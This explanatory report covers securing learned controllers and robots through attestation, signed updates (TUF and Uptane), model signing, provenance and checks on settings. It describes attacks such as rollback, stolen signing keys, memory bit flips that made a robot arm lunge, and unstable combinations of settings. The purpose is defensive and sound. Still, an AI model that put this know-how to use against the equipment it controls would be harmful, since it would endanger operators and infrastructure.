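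Since firmware checks can fail, NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resiliency, SP 800-193, ask for more than prevention. They cover firmware and the critical data it depends on, such as settings, and set out three functions:

1. Protection keeps unauthorised changes out, for instance by accepting only updates with a valid signature.
2. Detection finds changes that got in anyway, by checking the firmware and critical data against a trusted reference before using them.
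3. Recovery restores a known good version from a copy that the attacker cannot alter.

The Jeep's second chip lacked the first function, since it accepted any firmware the main chip sent. The U-Boot flaws show why recovery matters too. In the worst case, a device that no longer boots needs someone to open it and rewrite its memory chip, which would be very laborious across several thousand servers.

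Recovery is harder for a controller than for an office computer, because restoring firmware normally means restarting the device while the servers keep producing heat. The hall needs something else, such as the conventional controller, to run the fans during the restart. The recovery copy also has to be recent, or restoring it will bring back a flaw that an update had fixed.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

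Secure boot decides what may start, but leaves no proof that another machine can check. Measured boot supplies a record. Before each stage hands over control, it computes a hash of the next stage and adds it to a protected register, often in a chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). Software cannot write a chosen value to the register. It can only extend it:

*r*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function, *m*ₙ is the hash of the next stage, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, say *r*₀ = 0. After the bootloader it holds *r*₁ = H(0 ‖ *m*₁), and after the kernel *r*₂ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂). If an attacker has replaced the bootloader, *r*₁ will differ from the expected value, because the firmware measures the bootloader before running it. The false bootloader can add more hashes, but it would have to break the hash function to find one that gives the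 expected *r*₂. Only a restart clears the register, and then the measurements begin again.

Measured boot on its own stops nothing. It records a malicious kernel as readily as a genuine one, and somebody has to read the record. Remote attestation does this. Attestation is signed evidence from a device about which software and settings it has loaded, and the usual arrangement has a device that produces the evidence, a verifier that judges it and a relying party that acts on the judgement. In the hall, these could be the policy's server, a separate checking service and the message bus:

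1. The checking service sends the server a new random number.
2. The server's TPM signs that number and its register values with a private key that stays inside the chip.
3. The server returns the signature, with a log of everything it measured.
4. The checking service verifies the signature, recomputes the registers from the log and compares each entry with a list of approved hashes.
5. The message bus receives the result and accepts or refuses the server's fan commands.

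The random number prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence, and the private key identifies the particular server. Feng and colleagues stress that identity alone is not enough, since a device can prove which machine it is while running altered software.

### Is an attested machine a safe machine?

Attestation does not prove that a machine is safe, because the evidence can match the approved list even if the machine loaded other software, and approved software can still behave unsafely.

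Attestation evidence is only as reliable as the root of trust. *Mjolnir* (2026), which uses AI agents to look for flaws in roots of trust, notes that a fault there can let an attacker extract secret keys or forge the evidence. A fault in the boot ROM or the circuit design remains in every device already sold.

Approved software also has flaws. On 24 November 2026, Nvidia disclosed ten vulnerabilities, one of them critical, in software for its Jetson and IGX computers, according to *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) from the Japanese news site Security NEXT. A robot running the affected versions could pass attestation with every hash correct, even after the disclosure, until someone removed those versions from the approved list.

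The settings may be wrong even when the code is right. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker make a Jetson's start-up software use an insecure default. In Kaiser's case, too, a genuine script used a settings file that was not genuine. Amichai Yifrach, who found the March 2026 start-up flaw, says in a press release for his training course, abnews-wire's *Th3_H1tchH1ker Breaks NVIDIA Jetson Orin Secure Boot* (2026), that "Secure Boot verifies what starts." It does not guarantee that the machine will behave sensibly afterwards.

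Finally, memory can change after the measurement. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made a robot arm lunge at its operator by disturbing the memory of the computer that ran its learned policy. They used a developer kit to stand in for a locked-down device that boots only authenticated software. *GPUHammer* recommended error-correcting memory as a defence against flipped bits, but The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it on Nvidia workstation processors. Periodic attestation would not detect either attack if it only repeated the hashes from start-up.

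Attestation is still useful because it would expose a replaced kernel or bootloader that a reinstallation might miss, and an operator with hundreds of machines can use it to find the ones still running a flawed version. But it shows only which files a device had loaded at the time of measurement, not whether the device is safe.

### What the hall would have to measure

Attestation that stops at the kernel would miss all three of the changes that slowed the hall's fans to 50 per cent in the earlier example. The calibration offset and the lowered cap are settings, and the older policy is a file that loads after boot. A complete measurement has to continue up to the policy and out to the devices:

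| What to measure | What a mismatch would reveal | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware, kernel, drivers and start-up settings on the policy's server | Altered or outdated system software | Flaws in the approved versions |
| Management controller's firmware, using its own root of trust | Malicious firmware beneath the operating system | Use of a stolen administrator account |
| Model file, hashed as the server loads it | The older policy, or a swapped one | A backdoor planted before approval; later changes in memory |
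| Preprocessing code, scaling bounds and averaging window | A bound raised from 40 to 60°C | Bounds that were wrong when somebody approved them |
| Fan limits and cut-out threshold | The cap of 50 per cent | Whether the fans obey |
| Probe firmware and calibration | The offset of −3 degrees | A probe that has drifted or sits in the wrong place |
| Fan controller firmware and drive settings | Firmware that slows the motor | A worn or blocked fan |

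For the model's entry, the loader has to hash the bytes it passes to the processor, not just the stored file. The list of approved hashes also has to exclude old versions, or an older policy would still pass the check.

The probes are probably the hardest part to verify. A cheap sensor may have no protected register or private key. The server could read and record the sensor's calibration values, but the sensor's own firmware reports them, and altered firmware could report the original values while using others. Comparing the sensor's readings with those of a second thermometer of a different make is a better check than any hash.

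Measuring settings exactly also makes maintenance harder. Operators have good reasons to change set points and limits, and if those values are measured exactly, every change produces a mismatch. Staff will soon ignore an alarm that goes off every week. One compromise is to require an exact match for code, models and calibration, and to check everyday settings against a permitted range.

### Message keys that depend on attestation

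Attestation is of little use if the fans accept the server's commands whatever the result. One remedy is to tie the result to the keys that authenticate messages. Feng and colleagues describe how a remote verifier can assess a robot's software before assigning the robot a critical task or releasing sensitive data. Such a verifier could also withhold a message key until the software passes.

A TPM can do this without a network connection. It can seal a key to chosen register values, so that it releases the key only when the registers hold those values. Suppose the hall's fan controllers accept only commands authenticated with a sealed key, and the server's measurements include the model. A server that loads the older policy gets different register values, so it cannot obtain the key or command the fans. In a robot, the same method could protect the keys that the planning program uses to prove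 its identity to the motor controllers. SecEdge, a security company, sells a firmware TPM for Jetson that combines the parts this design needs: measured boot, device identity and key management. Its announcement is marketing and contains no test results.

Once the TPM has released a sealed key, the server keeps it, so an intruder who takes control of the server an hour later can use the key to send commands that the fan controllers accept as genuine. A verifier can reduce this risk by issuing keys that expire after, say, an hour and requiring new evidence before each renewal. It can also refuse to renew the key of a machine whose software turns out to be flawed, which is not possible with a key sealed to fixed values. But a compromised machine would still pass every renewal if the intruder left the measured files unchanged.

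Short-lived keys make the cooling depend on the checking service. With sealed keys, staff must seal the key again for each new firmware version, because even a legitimate update changes the register values. If they forget, a healthy server loses control of the fans at its next restart. The fan controllers therefore need a safe fallback for when commands stop arriving, such as handing over to the conventional controller or running at full speed.

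## Update channels and the authority to replace a policy

Every legitimate update changes the hashes that attestation must check against, so whoever issues updates also decides what counts as approved software. In the server hall, the update server can replace the policy, the fan controllers' firmware and the list of approved hashes. An attacker who controls that server can install a different policy and make it pass attestation.

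Before installing an update, a device needs to establish five things:

1. Someone with the authority to approve the update did so.
2. The files are exactly the ones that person approved.
3. No newer version has replaced them.
4. The update is meant for this device.
5. Its parts belong together.

A digital signature on each file settles the first two. The other three need more information, and if that information is missing, an attacker can exploit the gap without forging anything.

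### Valid signatures on the wrong software

Uptane, a standard for software updates in vehicles, lists several attacks that use only genuine, correctly signed files. All of them would work against a hall that checked only signatures.

In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old release, such as the hall's older policy with its still-valid signature. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps answering the hall's update checks with the release already installed. The server finds no newer release, so a fault that the developers have fixed stays in place.

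Mismatched parts are harder to spot. A new release might contain a retrained network and a settings file that raises the upper scaling bound from 40 to 60°C. An attacker could let the settings file through but block the retrained network. When the air is at 27°C, the old network would then receive the value that represented 18°C in its training. The fans would drop to their minimum of 30 per cent and not reach 80 per cent until the air was at about 40°C, so the cut-out would have to take over at 32°C.

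The opposite mismatch is safer but wasteful. With the new network and the old settings, 27°C becomes 26/39, or about 0.67. The new network treats this value as 40°C, so the fans run at full speed. An interrupted download could cause either mismatch without an attacker.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that divides signing authority among four roles. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, each role signs its own small file of information about the release, and each file has an expiry date.

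| Role | What its file contains | What the file is for |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for each role, and how many of them must sign | Replacing a lost or stolen key |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the files to install | Detecting altered files |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current targets files | Detecting combinations that were never released together |
| Timestamp | Hash and size of the current snapshot file | Detecting old information presented as new |

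When the hall's server checks for an update, it works through these files in order:

1. It fetches any new root file. Enough holders of the old keys must have signed it, as well as enough holders of the new ones.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version number has not gone down.
3. If the timestamp file points to a new snapshot, the server fetches that and compares its hash.
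4. It fetches the targets file with the version number given in the snapshot, and checks its signatures.
5. It downloads the model and settings, and installs them only if their hashes and sizes match the targets file.

The last step prevents the mismatch above only if the installer waits for every file in the release before installing any of them. If it installs each file as it arrives, an attacker can still cause the mismatch by blocking one.

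A role's threshold is the number of signatures it needs. If the targets role needs two of three engineers to sign, a thief with one engineer's key cannot approve a policy. The timestamp role usually has to sign automatically at short intervals, so its key stays on a networked machine, where theft is more likely. A thief with only that key could hide newer releases by signing fresh timestamps for the current one, but could not introduce new software. The Update Framework keeps the snapshot role separate partly so that its key can stay offline.

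Expiry dates limit how long a freeze can go unnoticed. If the timestamp file expires after a day, an attacker who blocks new ones has at most a day before the server can detect the problem. This protection depends on a trustworthy clock, since a device with its clock set back would accept expired files. An expired timestamp should raise an alarm without stopping the policy, because otherwise an outage at the update server would interrupt the cooling.

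Programmers can still get these checks wrong. AKAOMA's *theupdateframework CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists a 2022 flaw in go-tuf, a version of TUF written in the Go language. Its rollback checks did not work properly, so an attacker could install older software. A check also has to be switched on, and it had not been switched on in some equipment that attackers damaged in Poland.

### What Uptane adds for vehicles

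A car has many small computers, called electronic control units, from different suppliers. Some have little memory, and some can reach the internet only through another unit. Uptane adapts TUF to these conditions. The first version of the standard came out in July 2019 and version 2.1.0 in June 2023, according to Uptane.

Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository holds the approved software and is controlled by people, who change it fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automatic and selects which of those images each vehicle should install. The vehicle sends the Director a signed list of the software its units are running. The Director compares this list with its own inventory, works out which images are compatible, and signs instructions that name each unit by an identifier such as its serial number. This process meets the fourth and fifth requirements, which an ordinary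 signature does not meet.

A unit that performs full verification checks the signed information from both repositories and confirms that the image's name, length and hashes match. The hardware type and the release counter, a number that rises with each version, should also match. A unit that performs partial verification checks only the time and the Director's signed targets file. Uptane requires full verification for the primary unit, which downloads updates for the others, and recommends it for the rest.

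### A stolen Director key

In a hypothetical driverless shuttle, the primary unit runs a learned driving policy and performs full verification, while the motor controller performs only partial verification. A thief copies the Director's targets key, which is exposed because the Director signs instructions automatically.

The primary unit compares the thief's instructions with the Image repository, finds no match for a malicious policy and rejects it. It also checks images for the other units, so it would reject malicious firmware for the motor controller too. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* notes that to get past the primary unit, the thief also needs a way to send messages directly on the vehicle's internal network. The motor controller would then accept any firmware the thief had written.

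| What the thief tries to install | Primary unit with the policy | Motor controller, reached directly |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's own software | Rejected, because the Image repository has no match | Accepted |
| A genuine older version | Rejected if the manufacturer uses release counters | Accepted |
| Genuine images that do not work together | Possible, if the instructions also pass the Director's snapshot and timestamp checks | Accepted |

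The thief cannot replace the policy but can still change how the shuttle moves by altering the motor controller's firmware. The stolen key is also hard to revoke. Uptane says a unit with partial verification has no truly secure way to do this, because it does not process the root file.

This is still much better than a scheme with a single signing key, where the same theft would let the thief replace the policy, possibly across the whole fleet. However, Uptane's protection depends on the attacker not having compromised both repositories.

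### What a model signature covers

TUF and Uptane can deliver a model like any other file. Developers have created a separate standard for signing models, which often pass through public sites before reaching the machine that runs them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists the hash of every file in a bundle and carries one signature over the list. The bundle can include weights, configuration, datasets and the tokenizer.

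Signing the list as a whole helps guard against mismatched parts. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that separate signatures could let a model's files become inconsistent with each other and would complicate verification. A single signature over the directory would also cover a chat template.

Preprocessing and limits are included only if the developer puts them in the directory. The hall's scaling bounds and averaging window belong in it because the network works correctly only with the right values. The fan limits are probably better left out and signed with a different key, because otherwise anyone who could approve a new policy could also loosen the limits on it.

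The person who verifies the model can also exclude files from the signature check. IBM's *Signature verification* page for its Granite models has users skip two paths that belong to the version-control system. Skipping those is harmless, but if a settings file were skipped, the check would not detect changes to it.

A model signature covers a list of hashes, which does not show whether a newer version exists, so an old signed policy would still pass verification. Signed models therefore still need The Update Framework (TUF).

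Adoption of model signing is further along among publishers than among the programs that run models. Nvidia has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. In *Signing the Future*, a July 2026 OpenSSF interview, Mihai Maruseac describes work with the model-sharing site Kaggle to sign models at upload and verify them on its servers. He says frameworks such as PyTorch might in future check a model's signature before loading it. For now, an operator usually has to add that check, and CoSAI recommends running it just before the model is loaded from disk into memory.

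### Build systems that sign malicious output

If an intruder alters a model before the developer signs it, the signature covers the altered version and every check described so far passes. In the interview, Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training restarted from the corrupted copy and produced a less accurate model, and a signature added at the end would still have been valid.

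Uptane leaves compromised build systems to other tools and suggests in-toto. With in-toto, whoever carries out each production step can sign a record of its inputs and outputs. For the hall, one record could give the hash of the exported operating data, a second could link that data and the training code to the trained network, and a third could link the network to the compressed file on the server. If someone swaps the network between training and compression, its hash in the third record will not match the one in the second.

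Records like these are called provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for securing software production that organisations can adopt in stages. Version 1.2 added a track for protecting source code. Similarly, OpenSSF plans for version 2 of its model-signing format to combine the signature with other signed statements, such as that one model is a compressed version of another.

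Provenance makes tampering between steps visible, but an intruder who controls the training machine can produce a malicious network and sign an accurate-looking record of it. The strongest check is for someone else to repeat the step on a separate machine and compare the results. Debian, a free operating system, has made this routine for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96 per cent of the packages in one Debian release came out identical in repeated test builds.

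Models lag far behind. People who run language models on their own computers usually use quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. These copies often come from someone other than the original developer, whose signature covers only the original. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face in August 2026. By their criteria, none disclosed enough for an outsider to reproduce its file exactly.

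That zero is partly a result of the test, which required a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and the file format has no field for one. When Liu and Tsai filled in two missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced 7 of 8 files exactly on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. The poor result was therefore due more to missing records than to the task being impossible. But quantisation is much easier to repeat exactly than training, so even good records might leave the origin of a policy's behaviour unverified.

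### Unsigned firmware in consumer robots

Some robots on sale lack even a basic signature check. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a window-cleaning robot. Using an AI agent under human supervision, they reported 38 weaknesses and rated 30 of them critical or high. These were security tests, not attacks, and the paper does not describe a learned controller in any of the three products.

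Two of the three had unsigned firmware. The exoskeleton protected its updates only with a 16-bit checksum, a short number that catches accidental errors but can be recalculated by anyone who alters the file. The window cleaner accepted firmware data from a nearby device without a login or a signature, and its official updates travelled over an unencrypted connection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sent it harmless, unsigned test data, which it accepted. This did not establish that altered firmware would run or change how the window cleaner moved.

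Every unit of the lawnmower used the same credentials for the manufacturer's message server. The researchers found 267 connected lawnmowers there and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. Their inventory contains no finding about the lawnmower's firmware signatures.

The security company IOActive, which contributed to the assessment, tested more than a dozen robots in 2017. Its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that it found nearly 50 vulnerabilities that year, including unsigned firmware updates. Four of the six manufacturers it contacted replied, two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one vulnerability took more than a year to fix. In 2026, the exoskeleton's maker said it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

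IOActive, which sells security assessments, concludes that none of the three newer robots had any of the basic controls it recommended in 2017. That conclusion is stronger than the inventory supports for the lawnmower's firmware. The 2017 group also included industrial and humanoid robots, so the comparison is between different products and cannot show whether robots in general have improved. Still, manufacturers were selling robots with unsigned firmware nine years after researchers had publicly warned about it.

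### The manufacturer's own access

Signatures do not protect an operator from the company that holds the signing key. In autumn 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to cut them off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Both were conventional vehicles with human drivers.

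*We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, by the operator Ruter, reports that the manufacturer, Yutong, could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, for updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could use this access to stop or disable the bus. The cameras had no internet connection. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong used, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever used its access to stop or disable a bus.

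Yutong disputes the conclusion. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it installs remote updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates cover comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between what Yutong's rules allow and what is technically possible. The approval policy protects the operator only if the bus blocks unapproved updates.

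Ruter is therefore adding its own controls. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter can easily isolate the bus and can delay updates to inspect them before they reach it. Ruter is also developing firewalls and tightening its purchasing requirements. It expects such controls to become harder to apply as vehicles become more integrated and autonomous.

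The operator could also hold one of the required signing keys. Uptane allows a manufacturer to require signatures from several parties for the same image, so a bus could reject any update that lacked the operator's signature. The operator would then need staff who could evaluate updates, and slow approval would delay urgent repairs.

The VDL bus avoids the problem because it cannot receive remote updates. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that changing its software requires a physical connection. That makes repairs slower, as the Jeep recall showed. The security company ESET points out in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that the remote channel a manufacturer uses to repair a whole fleet quickly also lets an attacker reach all of it.

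### Blocking old versions and returning to a good one

ESET recommends that every deployment be able to return to an earlier version, because updates can introduce unexpected behaviour. Rollback protection is designed to prevent the installation of earlier versions. This conflict is more serious for learned policies than for most software, because a retrained network can pass its tests and still control a real room badly.

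One solution is to release the old version again under a new number. Suppose release 7 makes the hall's fans surge up and down, and release 6 worked well. The developers sign the files from release 6 again as release 8. The server accepts them because 8 is higher than 7, and it still rejects the original release 6 package if an attacker sends it. This keeps the decision with the people who hold the signing keys, but they must be available, and the server must be able to reach the update channel.

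A backup on the device works faster and without a connection. Uptane recommends that a unit with little storage save a copy of its last working image elsewhere before overwriting it. But an attacker who can make the new version fail may be able to force the device back to the old one. To limit this, the hall's developers could set a minimum version separately from the release number and raise it only when they learn that an older release is unsafe. The server could then return to any release above the minimum, though an attacker might also be able to force it back to one of those releases.

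Whichever method the operator uses, the backup has to contain the whole release. Restoring the old network but keeping the new scaling bounds would produce the same mismatch as a blocked download.

An old policy may also no longer suit the room, because the operator may have added servers or moved racks since the developers trained it. A release that once worked could now provide too little cooling, even with every file intact. The conventional controller is therefore a better first fallback, because it can hold the temperature while engineers test whether the older policy still works.

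## Configuration, calibration and instructions

A server hall can overheat even when every file in it is genuine, if its scaling bounds do not match its network. These bounds are part of the hall's configuration, which an attacker can often edit without a signing key.

### What a setting can change

| Part of the control path | Examples of settings | Effect of a bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Calibration, scaling bounds, noise filters, the list of features a model reads | The policy responds sensibly to false information |
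| Policy | The choice of model file, a language model's system prompt | A different model runs, or the same model follows different instructions |
| Envelope, and the control loops beneath the policy | Gains, speed caps, alarm thresholds | Equipment overshoots, or an alarm stays silent |

A gain sets how strongly a controller responds to an error. The hall's straight-line policy has a gain of 10 because it adds 10 percentage points of fan speed for each extra degree. In a machine with no learned model, the gains are a large part of the policy because they define the formula that turns errors into commands.

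System prompts could go in the first row, because they reach the model as text along with the user's message. They are in the second because operators use them to specify how the model should behave.

Calibration is especially important in robots. A robot arm's sensors measure how far each motor has turned, and the controller uses the calibration to convert that measurement into a joint angle. If someone shifts the calibration by 5 degrees, the controller will hold the joint 5 degrees away from its target and record the position as correct.

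### Why settings get fewer checks than code

A developer can sign one model for a thousand halls, but each probe has its own calibration values, so these can't be signed in advance. A technician enters them on site, perhaps in the middle of a repair. Configurations are also hard to test, since ten settings with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Developers usually test the defaults and a few other combinations.

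Companies also like to change settings quickly. *Code Orange* (2025), by Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, describes how the company released new software first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90 per cent of its servers within seconds. This helped Cloudflare respond quickly to new attacks, but it also spread mistakes just as fast.

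Factories can be lax about who changes a robot's settings. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of robotics specialists in which 28 per cent of respondents did not enforce access rules on the robot's controller, and in many cases employees were not accountable for changes to its programs. Only 20 of the 50 people contacted replied, and most of those were academics, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

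### An industrial robot with altered settings

Quarta and colleagues also carried out the founding experiment on this subject, attacking a caged six-joint ABB arm with a 6-kilogram payload. The arm ran on a conventional controller with no learned model. The researchers asked whether an attacker who had broken into the controller could make the arm inaccurate, endanger people or damage the arm, and they described five classes of attack.

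| Class of attack | What the attacker changes | How far the researchers took it |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Gains, speed limits, the recorded weight and shape of the arm | Measured the effect on the moving arm |
| Displayed state | What the operator's handheld screen shows | Built a false screen and ran it |
| Actual state | The robot's operating mode, without the operator's knowledge | Found signs in another ABB robot's software that this was possible |
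| Task program | The sequence of movements | Gained the access needed, but reported no physical result |
| Calibration | The link between sensor signals and joint positions | Prepared the files, but never started the arm with them |

In the control-loop test, the researchers halved one gain for the first joint and told the arm to move in a straight line. Its path differed from the normal one by less than 2 millimetres. They judged that this could ruin a workpiece, depending on the job. An operator watching the arm would probably see nothing wrong and have no reason to press the emergency stop.

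The false screen endangered people more directly. It showed that the motors were off and the robot was in manual mode, when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. Someone who trusted the screen could have walked up to an arm that was about to move. The researchers altered the screen's unsigned firmware, so a settings check alone would not have stopped the attack.

Calibration tampering was not tested because it could have destroyed the arm. At start-up, the sensing equipment sends its calibration data to the controller, which then uses its own copy. If an attacker alters that copy while the arm is still, a joint can move unexpectedly when the arm starts. If the arm is already moving, a controller that supervises speed and position may detect the problem and stop the arm, though an attacker could repeat the change to keep it stopped. A technician who normally operated the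 arm examined the altered files and confirmed that they would damage it. This is an informed opinion, but it is weaker evidence than the 2-millimetre result.

The controller encrypted its most sensitive settings, but anyone with a copy of its software could work out the keys. Quarta and colleagues recommended digital signatures instead. The manufacturer would give each customer a certificate to sign code and settings only for that customer's robots. Programmers could still experiment if the robot required signatures on their programs only in automatic mode. ABB fixed or mitigated all the vulnerabilities the researchers had found in its products.

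A learned policy that sent target positions to this arm would have the same inaccuracy, though a camera might let it correct some of the error.

### Two safe values that are unsafe together

The simplest defence is to give every setting a permitted range. This often fails, because two values that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

Suppose a hypothetical drone corrects its tilt many times a second. One setting, *a*, multiplies the measured tilt, and another, *b*, determines how much of the result the drone removes at each step. If the tilt is *e*, the drone removes *a* × *b* × *e*, which leaves:

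*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *ab*) × *e*ₙ

The tilt dies away only if 1 − *ab* is between −1 and 1, so *ab* must be between 0 and 2. Suppose both settings have a default of 1 and a permitted range of 0.2 to 1.8, and a gust tilts the drone by 1 degree.

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | Tilt after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 |
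| 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.24 | −2.2, 5.0, −11.2 |

A tester who changes one setting at a time sees the drone wobble and then settle, so the tester approves both ranges. But when both settings are at 1.8, the drone swings wider and wider and soon crashes.

The manufacturer could lower both maximums to 1.4, which would keep the product below 2. But this would also forbid *a* = 1.8 with *b* = 0.5, which is safe because the product is 0.9. A rule that limits the product would allow that pair and still refuse the dangerous ones. The drone would have to look up the current value of one setting whenever someone changes the other to apply this rule.

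### Unstable combinations in a real autopilot

Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, looked for such combinations in ArduPilot, a free autopilot that several drone manufacturers use. ArduPilot's flight control is conventional. The only learned model in the study was part of LGDFuzzer, the researchers' search tool, which worked in three steps:

1. A neural network learned from about 308,000 log entries, recorded in simulated flights, to predict a drone's next state from its current state, sensor readings and settings.
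2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidates and keeps the best, searched for settings that made the predicted state differ most from the recorded one.
3. A simulator flew the most suspicious combinations to find out what really happened.

The prediction step saved a great deal of time, because a single simulated mission took 20 to 120 seconds.

LGDFuzzer searched 20 settings, all within their documented ranges. It checked 46,500 combinations and flagged 2,319, of which the simulator confirmed 2,036 (88 per cent). In 968 cases the motors risked running out of thrust, and in 500 the drone strayed from its route. Two drones got stuck and two crashed.

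ArduPilot's pre-flight check would have rejected the other 564 combinations as dangerous, but the autopilot accepted them in the air because it did not apply that check during flight.

Han and colleagues verified 106 of the combinations on real drones. In one flight, the drone left its route and could not stabilise itself even after the pilot switched it to landing mode. An operator who notices a bad setting in flight may therefore be too late to correct it.

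Han and colleagues also tested ranges from an earlier tool, RVFuzzer, which can choose limits for each setting separately. For six settings, those ranges still contained 1,175 of the combinations they had flown in the simulator, and 699 of these were unstable. This confirms that setting ranges one at a time leaves many unsafe combinations inside them. The 59 per cent rate can't be applied to all permitted settings, because LGDFuzzer had picked these combinations for looking suspicious.

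Their own ranges for the six settings contained 7 tested combinations, and none was unstable. This is only weak evidence that the ranges are safe, because they chose the ranges using the same test results.

For the full set of 20 settings, they produced 143 alternative sets of ranges, from strict to permissive. One strict set contained 28 tested combinations, 1 of them unstable, while a permissive set contained 236, 133 of them unstable. Stricter ranges also rule out some useful settings, as lowering both maximums to 1.4 did in the two-value example, so operators who want a drone that can fly fast or lean steeply have to accept more risk.

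### How a changed setting spreads

*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) traces how the ArduPilot autopilot turns a command into movement through a chain of control loops. The first loop compares the drone's position with its target and sets a speed, the next turns that speed into an acceleration and then a tilt, and the last ones control the rotation and the motors. Each loop's output is the next one's target, so a bad gain early in the chain gives every later loop the wrong target.

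Their analysis, first released in December 2025, covers several kinds of setting besides gains:

- Limits on the motors can be too loose, which risks damage, or so tight that they cut off legitimate corrections.
- Thresholds determine when the drone switches to a safe mode. If they are too high, it can ignore a fault.
- The frequency of the control loop matters at both extremes. A slow loop reacts late, and a very fast one can overload the processor.
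- Noise settings tell the drone how much to trust each sensor. If it treats a good sensor as noisy, it relies more on its own predictions and may be slow to notice that they are wrong.

The last kind is hard to detect because the sensor still works and its readings are accurate. Konapalli and colleagues derived these effects from equations and code, and left measuring them to future work. Their list is useful for deciding what to test, and Han and colleagues' flights are the better evidence that such changes cause crashes.

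### Checking a new value against the others

In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) built a defence for drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs) against settings that are each within range but unsafe together. When a message would change a setting, a monitor between the ground station and the autopilot compares the new value with the current values of related settings. It passes the message on only if the combination satisfies a rule.

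The threat model was an attacker who controlled the ground station, and could therefore send correctly authenticated commands, and who had also broken into the drone's network software. Such an attacker could send commands that bypassed an ordinary monitor, so the network software ran in a separate compartment that could not alter the monitor or the autopilot.

In tests on simulated drones with two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, the monitor detected all three attacks, one of which used inaccurate bounds. The whole defence raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 on PX4. Most of the added delay came from isolating the network software. The monitor itself added only about a quarter of a millisecond and used 14 megabytes of memory.

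Writing a correct rule is harder than running it. Their example caps one setting at the product of three related gains, each with an adjustable weight. If the weights are positive, the cap rises with the gains, yet the crash that motivated the rule happened when two of those gains were already high. One of the gains also defaults to zero, so at default settings the rule would reject every positive value of the capped setting. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a plausible check on several settings together can be wrong.

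Amorim and colleagues did not report how many legitimate changes the monitor refused. They acknowledge that a skilled pilot might need a forbidden command, such as opening a parachute early to avoid a collision. They let engineers adjust the rules, which makes the rules another group of settings that need protection.

### A bad file at Cloudflare

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 was an accident involving a machine-learning model in everyday use. The model scores each request to a website to indicate whether it probably came from a person or a program, and website owners can use the score to block automated traffic. Every few minutes, the software running the model received a new feature file, which listed the properties of a request for the model to consider.

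Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions. The change was meant to improve security, but it made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the feature file. The software allowed at most 200 features. About 60 were normally in use, but the bad file exceeded the limit.

Two versions of the software were running. The new one crashed and showed visitors error pages. The old one kept running but scored all traffic as zero, so websites that blocked low scores turned away many real people. The second failure is more worrying for an AI controller, because equipment would keep acting on meaningless output without any sign of a crash.

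Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file sent out every five minutes could be good or bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the cause hard to find. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and the company's engineers at first suspected an attack. They later restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began.

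The outage shows that a data file can disable a model across a whole network without changing its weights. Cloudflare's own staff made the change, so the outage does not show that an outsider could have planted the file. A deliberate attacker would probably avoid such an obvious error. A file with 60 slightly wrong features would have stayed under the limit and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

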